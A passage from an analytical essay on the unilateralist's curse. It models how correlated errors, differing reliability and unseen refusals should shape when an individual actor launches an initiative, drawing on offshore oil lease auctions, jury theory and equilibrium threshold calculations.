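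Imitation creates dependence even when people start with different evidence. Kaniovski describes models by Boland and colleagues in which an opinion leader influences the vote. If one of our five actors judges first, and each of the others copies that verdict half the time and judges alone otherwise, at least one actor favours the harmful initiative 40% of the time and a majority does so 13% of the time. These figures are close to those for ρ = 0.5. Kaniovski also mentions a model by Berg in which each person's accuracy depends on all the votes before theirs, and the group can become stuck on the wrong answer.

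The effect of discussion depends on what people exchange. If our five actors share all their evidence and each adopts the average of the five original estimates, their errors become identical, so ρ = 1. The average is also more accurate than any one estimate, and they launch the harmful initiative only 1.3% of the time. If they all defer to whoever speaks first, ρ is also 1, but they launch it 16% of the time. Someone who learns that a group agrees after discussing an initiative would therefore need to ask whether its members compared their evidence or only their conclusions.

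### Counting the same evidence twice

A proposer who notices that others have held back may treat each refusal as a separate verdict. Suppose four other actors have each judged the initiative and rejected it. (As the previous section explained, silence does not always mean this.) The initiative is worth either +1 or −1, and the proposer initially thinks the two values are equally likely. If the actors' errors have a spread of 1, each actor reaches the right verdict 84% of the time, so one verdict shifts the odds by a factor of 0.84/0.16, or about 5.3.

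The proposer's favourable estimate makes the odds 5.3 to 1 that the initiative is good. If the other four judged independently, their refusals together give odds of 5.3⁴ to 1 against, or about 790 to 1. The combined odds are then 149 to 1 against, which leaves less than a 1% chance that the initiative is good.

Now suppose the four refusals all rest on one consultant's report, to which nobody added anything. The proposer then has one favourable verdict and one unfavourable verdict, and the chance that the initiative is good is 50%. Treating the refusals as four separate verdicts would count the same report four times.

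Most real cases will be somewhere in between. If the four actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another and none with the proposer's, all four hold back 63% of the time when the initiative is harmful and 2.1% of the time when it is good. Their joint refusal is then 29 times as likely if the initiative is harmful as if it is good, which makes it about as strong as two independent verdicts, and the chance that the initiative is good is 15%. The proposer still has strong reason to doubt the initiative, but much less than if the four refusals were independent.

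The mistake can also favour acting. A proposer who finds three supporters learns little from their support if all three got their enthusiasm from the same article or from the proposer.

### What measured correlations tell us

Broomell and Budescu collect several measurements of the correlation between people's judgements. In one study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to estimate how many advertising pages it sold each year from 1965 to 1978. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

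These figures overstate ρ, because they compare judgements rather than errors. Two competent judges will agree partly because both are tracking the truth. If initiatives vary in true value with a spread of 1, and two actors judge them with independent errors of spread 1, their estimates will correlate at 0.5 even though ρ is zero. Broomell and Budescu give a way to remove the effect of the truth. In the simplest case, where both judges are equally accurate, it amounts to

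ρ = (r − v²) / (1 − v²)

where r is the correlation between the two judges and v is each judge's correlation with the true values. Two doctors whose judgements correlate at 0.76 have an error correlation of 0.53 if v is 0.7, but only 0.33 if v is 0.8. The adjustment matters for the number of judges too. Using 0.60 as ρ would make the thirteen people at *Time* worth 1.6 independent judges. If v was 0.6 (an assumed figure), ρ was 0.375 and they were worth 2.4.

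Broomell and Budescu ran an experiment in which they knew the true values. Sixteen fantasy-baseball players, in four groups, estimated the worth of anonymous professional players from a few statistics. Two of the groups received four statistics each. In the group whose statistics correlated at 0.49 on average, the participants' judgements correlated at 0.77. In the group whose statistics correlated at 0.74, the judgements correlated at 0.88. Across all four groups, the correlations between judgements ranged from 0.61 to 0.88. Individual judgements had an average correlation of 0.66 with the professionals' true worth. If we apply that average to every group, the error correlations are roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The groups had only three to five members each and the experimenters chose which statistics they saw, so the result is better evidence that shared data matters than of how large ρ is in other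 settings.

The errors of language models on a panel are also dependent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

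An actor facing a single initiative has no such record, and the available estimates can be misleading. Differences between the estimates reflect only the private part of each actor's error, because the shared part moves every estimate equally. Suppose five estimates scatter around their average with a spread of about 0.5. The actors' errors may be independent with a spread of 0.5, in which case they launch an initiative worth −1 only 11% of the time. Or their errors may have a spread of 1 and a correlation of 0.75, which would produce the same scatter but a launch rate of 33%. To distinguish these cases, the actor has to ask what each estimate is based on, and how far all of them would move if a common source turned out to be wrong.

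## Allowing for actors who judge better or worse

Two actors can work from separate evidence and still deserve different amounts of trust, because one judges better. The basic model excludes this possibility by drawing everyone's errors from the same distribution. Suppose instead that the errors are still independent, but each actor i has their own error spread, σᵢ.

### One careless actor among five

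How likely an actor is to launch a harmful initiative depends on how large −V* is compared with their usual errors, so we divide −V* by σᵢ. Let F now stand for the standard error distribution, the one with a spread of 1. Actor i then holds back with probability F(−V*/σᵢ). As in the basic model, the chance of a launch is 1 minus the product of these probabilities:

P = 1 − ∏ F(−V*/σᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means the product over all N actors. If every spread is 1, this is the original formula again.

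For example, four careful actors and one careless actor might each consider launching an initiative worth −1. Their errors are normal, with a spread of 0.5 for the careful actors and 2 for the careless one. A careful actor launches only if it overestimates the value by more than two spreads, so it holds back 97.7% of the time. The careless actor launches if it overestimates the value by more than half a spread, so it holds back 69.1% of the time. The probability that all five hold back is 0.977⁴ × 0.691, or 0.63, so the chance of a launch is 37%.

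The careless actor launches the initiative 31% of the time, and there is a 9% chance that at least one of the four careful actors does. When a launch happens, the careless actor, though only one of five, is among the launchers in 84% of cases and is the only launcher in 76%. The actors who launch a harmful initiative are therefore disproportionately those with poor judgement, even when most of the group judges well.

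These five actors behave quite differently from the original group of five equal actors, but the difference is easy to miss if you look at average accuracy. Their average squared spread is (4 × 0.25 + 4)/5 = 1, the same as in the original group.

| True value V* | Launch by five equal actors | Launch by four careful actors and one careless | Launches in which the careless actor takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
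| −0.5 | 84% | 70% | 57% |
| −1 | 58% | 37% | 84% |
| −2 | 11% | 16% | over 99% |
| −3 | 0.7% | 6.7% | over 99% |

The unequal group is safer when the initiative is mildly harmful, because four of its members rarely get it wrong. It is more dangerous when the harm is severe, about ten times as dangerous at V* = −3, because only the careless actor makes errors that large. Improving the careful actors' judgement does little to reduce this danger. Making all four perfect would lower the chance of a launch at V* = −1 only from 37% to 31%, whereas making the careless actor as careful as the others would lower it to 11%.

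"Careless" is a convenient label for actors with a large spread, but the spread can also come from having little data or working in an unfamiliar field, and the arithmetic is the same whatever the cause.

### When poor judges know that they are poor judges

When an initiative is good, by contrast, the careful actor is more likely to approve it. If V* is +1, the careful actor approves 98% of the time and the careless one 69%. If initiatives worth +1 and −1 are equally common, both actors want to act on exactly half of them, so willingness to act doesn't indicate who is the better judge.

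Most ideas for changing the world are probably not very promising. Suppose the value of initiatives averages −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so that only 16% of them are good. Actors who take their estimates at face value will want to launch more of these initiatives if they are worse judges. They will want to launch 19% if their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 33% if it is 2.

But an actor who knows that such initiatives are usually bad, and how noisy their own estimates are, can allow for both. The standard (Bayesian) correction starts from the average of −1 and moves only a fraction of the way towards the new estimate. Here that fraction is 1/(1 + σ²), or 80% for the careful actor and 20% for the other. If both estimate an initiative at +2, the careful actor revises this to +1.4 and still wants to act, while the other revises it to −0.4 and drops the idea. After this correction,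 the careful actor wants to launch 13% of all initiatives and the other only 1.3%.

The same two people now give the opposite result. In a group whose poor judges don't recognise their weakness, the person who wants to act is probably one of them, but where people do allow for their own errors, that person has probably learned something the others haven't. (The correction is only part of what a cautious actor needs, since it ignores what the others' inaction reveals.)

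Equally accurate people can also differ in their willingness to act. For example, an eager actor might say yes to 90% of good initiatives and 40% of harmful ones, while a cautious actor says yes to 60% of good ones and 10% of harmful ones. If good and harmful initiatives are equally common, both actors are right 75% of the time. Yet an initiative that the eager actor approves is 69% likely to be good, compared with 86% for one that the cautious actor approves. Under the one-is-enough rule, the eager actor launches four times as many harmful initiatives as the cautious one.

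### An expert and four ordinary members

As the previous section showed, a lone yes against several independent refusals is a bad sign when everyone is equally reliable. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the general formula. If n actors are each right with probability p and start with even odds, the chance that the initiative is good is

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n−2))

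With three or more actors, the chance that a lone yes is right is always below 50%. For five actors, it is 23% if each is right 60% of the time and about 0.1% if each is right 90% of the time. A lone yes is less credible when the actors are better judges, because the others' refusals are also more reliable.

The result changes if the lone yes comes from someone who judges better than the rest. Suppose a panel has one expert, who is right 90% of the time, and four ordinary members, who are each right 60% of the time. Their errors are independent, and the initiative is initially as likely to be good as harmful. The expert says yes and the other four say no. If the initiative is good, the expert is right and the others are all wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4⁴ = 0.0230. If it is harmful, the expert is wrong and the others are all right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.6⁴ = 0.0130. The chance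 that the initiative is good is therefore 0.0230/(0.0230 + 0.0130), or 64%.

Now suppose that exactly one member says yes but nobody knows which of the five is the expert. We have to add the cases in which an ordinary member says yes and the expert refuses. These have probability 4 × 0.6 × 0.4³ × 0.1 = 0.0154 if the initiative is good, and 4 × 0.4 × 0.6³ × 0.9 = 0.3110 if it is harmful. The totals are 0.0384 and 0.3240, so the initiative has only an 11% chance of being good.

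The figure drops so far because the expert, who makes up one fifth of the panel, gives only a tenth of the lone yeses. Ordinary members are much more likely to be wrong while everyone else is right. If we learned that the yes came from an ordinary member, the chance would fall further, to 5%.

Enough refusals can outweigh even a known expert's yes. If the expert is in favour and five ordinary members are against, the initiative has a 54% chance of being good. With six against, the chance is 44%. The same comparison gives the weight each person should have in a vote. If three of the four ordinary members had copied the fourth, the initiative would have an 86% chance of being good, given the expert's lone yes.

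We therefore can't infer much about a lone proposer from a group's average reliability. We need to know whether the better or the worse judges tend to want to act, and whether anyone can tell them apart. If only some people can tell, they can all reason correctly and still disagree. An expert who knows their own ability but can't demonstrate it will put the chance at 64%, while an observer will put it at 11%. More argument about the initiative may not close that gap, so they would do better to look for evidence of the expert's ability.

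### What happened when some oil companies knew more

Auctions of offshore oil leases provide unusually good evidence about unequal information, because researchers can tell from the outset which bidders are better informed and can later work out what each lease was worth. In *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, Hendricks and Porter (1988) studied 114 tracts off Louisiana and Texas that the American government sold between 1959 and 1969. Each tract lay next to one that a company had already leased, in an area where drilling had found oil or gas.

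Hendricks and Porter call the companies that owned the adjacent tracts "neighbours". Neighbours could use their drilling results to learn about the rock next door, while outsiders had only seismic surveys and whatever production they could observe. Companies submitted sealed bids, and the highest bidder normally won the lease, paid its bid and later gave the government a sixth of any revenue. Hendricks and Porter estimated each tract's revenue from production records up to 1980, then subtracted royalties and drilling costs.

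At least one neighbour bid on 83% of the tracts, and at least one outsider on 69%. Neighbours won 62% of the tracts they bid on and kept, on average, about 44% of the value of those they won. Outsiders roughly broke even. *Auctions for Oil and Gas Leases with an Informed Bidder* (Hendricks, Porter and Wilson, 1994) expresses the same result as a return on the winning bid, with neighbours getting back about 180% of what they bid and outsiders about 100%.

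*Bidding behaviour in OCS drainage auctions* (Hendricks and Porter, 1993) extended the profit figures to leases sold up to 1973. The amounts below are averages per tract in millions of 1972 dollars, after subtracting the winning bid. The standard error indicates how far chance alone might typically move each average.

| Who won | Tracts | Average net profit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 75 | +5.03 | 2.41 |
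| Outsider (all) | 49 | +0.99 | 2.46 |
| Outsider, and a neighbour had also bid | 37 | +1.91 | 3.24 |
| Outsider, and no neighbour had bid | 12 | −1.85 | 0.93 |

The last row is the closest to a unilateralist situation. When the companies that knew the geology stayed away, outsiders who went ahead lost money on average. An actor who knows that a better-informed party has examined an initiative and left it alone should treat that as a warning.

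The gap in profit between neighbours and outsiders is about $4 million per tract, but its standard error is roughly $3.4 million, so luck could account for a good deal of it. The bids provide stronger evidence. Hendricks and Porter tested how well the bids predicted a tract's eventual profitability when combined with public facts such as its size and the value of the tracts around it. The predictions accounted for 64% of the variation in profitability when they used the neighbours' bids, but only 15% when they used the outsiders' bids.

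Using both sets of bids raised the figure to 70%. Hendricks and Porter treat the increase as statistically insignificant because their test statistic, 3.22, is below a cut-off of 3.71. They seem to have used the wrong cut-off, since the usual one for a sample of this size is about 2.2. So the outsiders probably did know a little that the neighbours did not, though they knew far less overall.

Neighbours might have earned more because they could extract the oil more cheaply. Hendricks and Porter reject this explanation because outsiders with higher costs but equally good information would still have bid more for better tracts, whereas the outsiders' actual bids hardly followed the tracts' value. A more serious complication is that the neighbours seem to have cooperated. Of the 114 tracts, 74 had several neighbours, but fewer than twenty received bids from more than one neighbour. Had the neighbours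 competed, they would have bid more and lost much of their profit. The $5 million therefore reflects weak competition as well as better information.

The outsiders avoided the winner's curse and broke even because they knew they were badly informed and bid cautiously. They correspond to the poor judges who discount their own estimates. They still bid on some tracts, because if they never had, the neighbours could have won every tract at the minimum price, and an outsider could then have profited by offering slightly more. Actors who share a goal have no such reason to take part, because they lose nothing when a better-informed actor launches a good initiative instead.

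Caution has a drawback when the better-informed party is not the best one to act. *Bidder Asymmetries in Procurement Auctions*, a study of contracts to run passenger railways, found that the incumbent operator knew the value of a contract much more precisely than its rivals did, but was only slightly more efficient. If bidders had not adjusted their bids to this imbalance, the most efficient company would have won 43 percentage points more often.

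### Estimating one's own reliability

The oil companies could tell who was better informed by looking at a map. A proposer usually has to infer this, most obviously from past judgements. These are easy to misread because people tend to remember the initiatives that went ahead. Suppose initiatives have an average value of zero, and that both their true values and an actor's errors have a standard deviation of 1. Even if the actor is unbiased, the initiatives they approve will turn out worse than they estimated by 0.56 on average, because they are more likely to approve initiatives they have overestimated.

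Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, dealt with this by calculating what each company would have earned if it had won every tract it bid on, at the price it had offered. Texaco would have lost $1.18 million per tract. The tracts it bid on were profitable before subtracting the bids, so it was finding oil but consistently overestimating the tracts' value.

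Forest, a smaller company, also lost money on the tracts it won. But it would have earned $3.81 million per tract across all 142 of its bids, which was better than most of its rivals. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau suspect that it was merely unlucky. Anyone who looked only at completed projects would have concluded that both companies were poor judges. A proposer who wants to assess their own judgement fairly should also record estimates for initiatives that they rejected or that others carried out, and check all the estimates later.

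Forest had won 57 tracts, still too few to separate skill from luck with confidence. For some companies, the results of one or two tracts noticeably changed which bidding strategy would have been best for them. Few people considering a unilateral action have a record nearly as long as Forest's.

A member of the panel of five can use even a short record to estimate whether they are the expert. Suppose they start with a one in five chance of being the expert, then look up how often they were right in similar cases. Each correct judgement multiplies the odds that they are the expert by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each mistake multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The last column below gives the chance that an initiative is good if this member alone says yes.

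| Past record | Chance of being the expert | Chance that a lone yes is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 11% |
| 8 right out of 10 | 29% | 14% |
| 9 right out of 10 | 71% | 35% |
| 18 right out of 20 | 96% | 59% |
| Certain to be the expert | 100% | 64% |

A member who has been right nine times out of ten is probably the expert, but should still expect to be wrong when they alone say yes. The four refusals are evidence against the initiative and also evidence that the member is not the expert, because all four others would seldom disagree with a real expert. For a lone yes to be more likely right than wrong in this panel, the member would need to be 88% sure of being the expert before hearing the others' views.

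Private information can justify more confidence than a general record does, if the actor can say what it is. The neighbouring oil companies could point to a well they had drilled. A proposer with a comparable advantage should be able to name the measurement, document or experience that the others lack, and explain why it would change their minds. But the others may have private information too. People notice the evidence they hold and can only guess at what others hold, so everyone in a group may believe they know something special.

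If the others have access to the same facts, the proposer has less reason to claim an advantage. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They write that most of his peers with the necessary security clearance presumably did not think a leak would serve the common good. Those peers were allowed to read the documents, but they may not have read them or thought about publication. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the case may look different if we count outsiders, many of whom might have voted for the leak. Outsiders may have been good judges of what the public would gain from knowing, but they were worse placed to judge what the documents contained or what harm their release could do.

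Equal access to information doesn't guarantee equal judgement either. Before 1980, companies bidding for tracts in unexplored areas all relied on seismic surveys but interpreted them differently. Haile, Hendricks and Porter (2010), in *Recent U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Lease Bidding*, report that on tracts with two or more bids in that period, the second-highest bid averaged only 56% of the highest. Some of the difference came from bidding strategy, but a proposer who has studied the same material as everyone else could still be interpreting it better or worse than they do.

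Feeling confident does not help much, because careless actors can feel confident too. If all five members of the panel felt sure that they were the expert, each would believe that their lone yes was right 64% of the time, but together they would be right only 11% of the time. Strong enthusiasm can even be a bad sign. In the group with four careful actors and one careless one, when a careful actor wrongly approves the initiative worth −1, they estimate its value at +0.19 on average, because they are barely persuaded. When the careless actor wrongly approves it, their average estimate is +1.28. More than 99% of the estimates above +1 come from the careless actor, so an observer who trusted the most enthusiastic actor would nearly always pick the worst judge in the group.

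## Deciding alone when the actors cannot talk

The panel members in the previous section knew how many of their colleagues had refused, but actors in a unilateralist situation often know less. A laboratory deciding whether to publish a dangerous result may not know who else has found it, and asking around could give the result away. The laboratory can still allow for the curse by working out in advance what it could infer from the others not publishing.

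### Supposing that nobody else acts

Suppose five actors decide separately whether to launch an initiative, which goes ahead if any one of them launches it. Each actor's choice is decisive only if none of the other four launches it, so a rational actor asks what the initiative is worth given that nobody else acts.

The actor can safely choose as if nobody else will launch, even if they think it quite likely that someone will, because if someone else does, the actor's own choice won't change the outcome. If the others are competent and have considered the initiative, a decision by all of them to hold back would be evidence against its value.

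Bostrom and colleagues compare this reasoning with "bid shading" in auctions. A rational bidder offers what they would think the item was worth if they learned they had won. This is less than their initial estimate, because winning means that everyone else thought the item was worth less.

*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021), a paper on auctions, discusses a "wallet game" that shows how expensive it can be to forget this. Two people each know how much money is in their own wallet and bid for the combined contents of both. Suppose each wallet is equally likely to hold any amount up to $100, and the winner pays the loser's bid. Someone with $20 might expect the other wallet to hold $50, and so bid $70. If the other person reasons the same way, the bidder with $20 wins only when the other wallet holds less than $20. On average, the two wallets then contain $30 together, and the winner pays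 $60.

A safe bid in this game is twice the amount in one's own wallet. If two people who follow that rule tie, they must be holding the same amount, so a bidder with $20 should stop at $40. A bidder with $80 should go up to $160, which is more than their naive bid of $130. The adjustment depends on what a bidder learns from winning, and it can go either way. It goes only downwards for someone thinking of launching an initiative, since they are decisive only when everyone else has held back, and only upwards for someone with a veto.

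### The best threshold for acting

To turn this into a rule, we need to know how good initiatives usually are. Bostrom and colleagues assume that true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each actor's estimate adds an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. Every actor launches if their estimate is above the same threshold, T. We want the T that gives the group the best average result.

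Imagine one actor raising their threshold very slightly. This changes the outcome only if their estimate was almost exactly T and all the others were below T. If initiatives in that position are worth more than zero on average, the actor should not have raised the threshold. If they are worth less than zero, the actor should raise it further. At the best threshold they are worth exactly zero:

E[V* | own estimate = T, all other estimates < T] = 0

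Written out for N actors, the condition is

∫ v · φ(v) · φ(T − v) · Φ(T − v)^(N−1) dv = 0

Here v runs over the possible true values. The first φ is how common each value is, the second is how likely that value is to produce an estimate equal to T, and the last term is the probability that the other N − 1 estimates all fall below T.

The threshold T is 0 with one actor, 0.54 with two and 1.00 with four. The last two figures match those that Bostrom and colleagues report. In the two-actor case, an estimate of 0.54 by itself suggests a true value of 0.27 after the Bayesian correction from the previous section. Learning that the other actor's estimate was below 0.54 lowers this to 0.

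The table extends their calculation. The average gain counts an initiative's true value if somebody launches it and zero if nobody does.

| Actors | Best threshold | Launch if V* = −1 | Missed if V* = +1 | Average gain, naive actors | Average gain, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 12% | 10% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 9% | 6% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
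| 5 | 1.13 | 8% | 5% | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 1.84 | 4% | 1% | 0.09 | 0.35 |

For an initiative worth −1, the best threshold cuts the five actors' launch rate from 58% to 8%. But they also miss 5% of initiatives worth +1, which naive actors almost never miss. Adding more actors makes the group worse off if they are naive, but slightly better off if they use the right threshold. Five actors who could pool their estimates would gain 0.36, and someone who knew every true value would gain 0.40. So in this model the threshold recovers most of what the group loses by not talking.

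Eyster and Rabin (2005) modelled people who make only part of this adjustment. In their "cursed equilibrium", players correctly predict how often others will act but underestimate how far those actions depend on what the others know. The parameter χ measures this error, from 0 for a fully rational player to 1 for the naive actor, who sees no connection. Two actors with χ = 0.5 would launch at an estimate of 0.30, a little over half the best threshold.

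### When each actor has only a yes or a no

People often can't put a number on an initiative's value and know only whether it looks good or bad. Jury theorists have studied decisions of this kind. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that it may be irrational for everyone to vote according to their own evidence, even when all voters want the same thing. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied the idea to juries that must be unanimous to convict, where a vote to convict matters only if every other juror also votes to convict. They found that requiring unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely.

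A unilateralist situation has the same structure, because the group holds back only if every member does. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adapts Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model to it. There are N actors, and the initiative is equally likely to be good or harmful. Each actor receives a private signal, "good" or "bad". Each signal is right with probability p > 1/2, independently of the others. The actors all want the initiative to go ahead if and only if it is good, and at first we treat the two possible mistakes as equally bad.

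Suppose every actor follows their own signal, and one of them receives a good signal. That actor's choice changes the outcome only if the other N − 1 actors have all held back, which would mean that they all received bad signals. As the previous section showed, a lone good signal among three or more equally reliable actors is more likely to be wrong than right. With 15 actors who are each right 75% of the time, the odds are about 1.6 million to 1 against the initiative. The actor would do better to hold back, so following one's own signal is not an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies that nobody can improve on by changing their own.

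It doesn't follow that everyone should always hold back. If the others never act, whatever their signals, an actor learns nothing from their inaction. An actor with a good signal is then 75% sure that the initiative is good and should launch it. But the others can reason the same way, so everyone with a good signal would launch, which is the problem we started with.

The way out is for each actor to launch only sometimes when their signal is good. Call this probability r, and let actors with bad signals always hold back. If the initiative is good, each of the others stays silent with probability 1 − pr. If it is harmful, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)r. Their silence is still bad news, but weaker than before, since some of them may have had good signals and held back by chance. In equilibrium, it exactly cancels the actor's own good signal:

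(p/(1 − p)) · [(1 − pr)/(1 − (1 − p)r)]^(N−1) = 1

If we write c for (p/(1 − p))^(1/(N−1)), the solution is

r = (c − 1)/(pc − (1 − p))

With 15 actors and p = 0.75, c is 1.082 and r is 0.145, so each actor with a good signal launches about 15% of the time. The probability that someone launches a harmful initiative is 1 − (1 − 0.25 × 0.145)^15, or 43%, compared with 99% if everyone followed their signal. The probability that nobody launches a good one is (1 − 0.75 × 0.145)^15, or 18%.

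This is much better than naive behaviour but still poor. The fifteen together are wrong 30% of the time on average, even though they are all rational and want the same thing, while one of them deciding alone would be wrong 25% of the time. More actors would not help, since the two error rates approach 42% and 19% as the group grows. A majority vote among the fifteen would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

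The actors do worse here than in the numerical version because none of them can have strong evidence. A good signal is only three times as likely for a good initiative as for a harmful one. When estimates are numbers, actors can set a high threshold and act only on the strongest evidence. For example, an estimate above 1.84 (the threshold for twenty actors) is almost ninety times as likely if the initiative is worth +1 as if it is worth −1. An actor who can tell a strong impression from a weak one should therefore act only on strong ones and does not need to randomise.

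The best launch rate also depends on how bad each mistake is. If launching a harmful initiative is twice as bad as missing a good one, each of the fifteen should launch on a good signal only 5.6% of the time. The share of harmful initiatives launched then falls to 19%, but the group now misses 52% of good ones.

### Why the best shared rule is stable

We derived the threshold by asking what was best for the group, and the 15% by asking when no individual would want to change. More generally, Armstrong (2012) proves in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that if identical actors with the same goal cannot communicate, the best strategy they can all follow is an equilibrium, so none of them would gain by changing strategy alone.

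The proof compares one actor changing their probability of launching by a small amount with all N actors changing theirs by one Nth of that amount. Since the actors are identical, both changes have the same effect on the group's expected result, to a first approximation. If the shared strategy was already the best, the group's change can't improve the expected result, so the single actor's change can't either. Larger changes by one actor don't help, because the expected result depends linearly on any one actor's probabilities.

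McLennan (1998) makes a related argument about elections in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*. If everyone has the same goal, a change of strategy that helps one person also helps the group. So nobody has a reason to change if the group is already using the best available combination of strategies. This means that if sincere voting makes a group more accurate than any one member, there is also an equilibrium in which a group of rational voters is more accurate than any one member.

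These results show that an actor who shares the group's goal cannot do better by departing from the best threshold while the others keep to it. This helps a proposer who worries that restraint is a sacrifice others will exploit.

Actors have only a weak incentive to follow the mixed strategy, though. Armstrong shows that when the best strategy involves chance, a single actor can change its own probabilities of acting without affecting the expected result. In our example, if one of the fifteen actors launches on every good signal, harmful launches rise from 43% to 55% and missed opportunities fall from 18% to 5%, so the average error stays at 30%. If a second actor does the same, the average error rises to 33%, even though either change alone would have done no harm.

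An equilibrium can also be very bad. If everyone always launches, no single actor can change the outcome by holding back, so nobody has a reason to. Actors who want to rely on stability still have to find the right equilibrium, and preferably agree on it before the situation arises.

Armstrong notes that a group might do better still if its members had different roles. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a rule that only the tallest person able to act may decide, though they don't expect anyone to adopt it. In the yes-or-no example, this rule would reduce the average error from 30% to 25%. But a group of five actors who make numerical estimates would gain only 0.28 on average under the rule, compared with 0.33 under the shared threshold. Choosing one person in advance avoids the curse but ignores any strong evidence the others have.

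### When one actor judges better

Now suppose two actors differ in reliability, with independent errors that have spreads of 0.5 and 2. True values still have mean 0 and spread 1. Each actor needs their own threshold, set so that the initiative is worth zero on average when their estimate equals that threshold and the other actor's estimate is below the other threshold. Solving the two conditions together gives a threshold of almost exactly 0 for the more reliable actor and 7.35 for the less reliable one.

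The careful actor can ignore the careless actor's inaction, because someone who acts only on an estimate above 7.35 would hold back from almost any initiative. The careless actor has to consider that a much better judge looked at the initiative and rejected it. The careless actor's estimate would exceed 7.35 for only about one initiative in 2,000, so in practice they should never act.

Two naive actors gain an average of 0.27 per initiative. If the careless actor steps aside, the gain rises to 0.36, and using the exact thresholds adds almost nothing more. The effect is weaker when the gap between the actors is smaller. With spreads of 1 and 2, the thresholds are 0.06 and 3.3, and the less reliable actor should launch about 7% of initiatives. Voters face a similar choice, and *Aggregating Information by Voting* finds that people become more willing to abstain when their peers are better informed.

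All this assumes that the careful actor has actually considered the initiative. If not, the careless actor's threshold goes back to 0. The rule also fails if the two disagree about which of them is the careful one. If each believes they are, both will use a threshold of 0 and behave exactly like naive actors.

### What silence means when errors are correlated

Refusals are weaker evidence when errors are correlated, so the best threshold is lower. For two actors whose errors have a spread of 1, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.54 to 0.39. For five actors, it falls from 1.13 to 0.81, about the same as for three independent ones. If the errors are identical, the threshold is 0, since an actor who thinks well of the initiative knows that everyone else does too.

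A lower threshold means that the actors have less to learn from one another. Five actors with a correlation of 0.5 gain 0.30 on average at their best threshold, compared with 0.33 if they are independent, because no threshold can remove an error that they all share.

The threshold also depends on which actors share an error. In the earlier example, where the other four actors all rely on one consultant's report, the proposer should use the threshold for two actors, 0.54. If the proposer relies on the same report and adds nothing to it, the threshold is 0 and the proposer's decision is no more reliable than the report.

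### What if nobody knows the numbers?

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could use this method. People have a limited ability to calculate, and the value of a real initiative seldom comes as a single number. An actor also has to guess how many others there are (N), how strongly their errors are correlated (ρ) and how large those errors are (σ). Guessing these values would be of little use if a wrong guess did as much harm as ignoring the curse.

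We can test this with five independent actors whose errors have a spread of 1. Suppose the best threshold is 1.13, but they all share a mistaken belief and use the threshold that would be best if that belief were true.

| What the actors believe | Threshold they use | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the others | 0 | 0.21 |
| There are only two actors | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Their errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
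| The truth | 1.13 | 0.33 |
| There are twenty actors | 1.84 | 0.28 |
| Their errors have a spread of 2 | 2.20 | 0.22 |

Mistakes about the number of actors and the correlation do fairly little harm. Any threshold between about 0.5 and 1.8 gives these five actors a better result than one person deciding alone. A mistake about the size of the errors is more serious. Actors who think they are twice as error-prone as they are become so cautious that they lose nearly all the benefit of allowing for the curse. If they instead underestimate their errors, using a threshold of 1.13 when the spread is 2, they gain 0.19, compared with 0.24 from the best threshold and 0.09 from naive behaviour.

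An actor should therefore put most effort into estimating σ. The best threshold is close to a fixed multiple of σ. For five independent actors, this multiple is 1.13 when errors are as large as the spread of true values, 1.10 when they are twice as large, and 1.15 when they are a little over half as large. A proposer who thinks about five people have judged an initiative could require an estimate slightly more than one typical error above zero.

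That rule assumes that initiatives are worth zero on average. If initiatives of this kind are worth −1 on average, a lone actor should require an estimate of at least 1.0 before acting, and each of five actors should require at least 1.6. Of that 1.6, 1.0 is due to the low average value and 0.6 to the curse.

The others may not be following the rule. If a proposer knows that the other four are naive, the best threshold rises from 1.13 to about 3.3, because naive actors launch whenever their estimate is above zero, so it is strong evidence of harm if none of them launches. The proposer therefore does better to be more cautious when the others are reckless, though intuition may suggest the opposite. People do sometimes adjust for being decisive, as many mock jurors did in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), but a proposer can't count on the others to do so.

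A proposer who can't estimate any of these numbers can still imagine learning that several capable people had examined the initiative and all decided against it. If learning this would change the proposer's mind, they should not launch the initiative on their own judgement now.

Many decisions don't need even this much care, because someone else will check them later. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. Many competitors are running similar searches, so the researcher may well be overestimating the drug. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on anyway, since drug development has many later stages designed to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such protection exists, as with new technologies, weakly regulated products and small risks of extreme harm. Governments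 had no effective way of catching dangerous pollution when leaded petrol appeared in the 1920s, so he argues that its designer should have taken much more care.

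## What experiments show about people who can act alone

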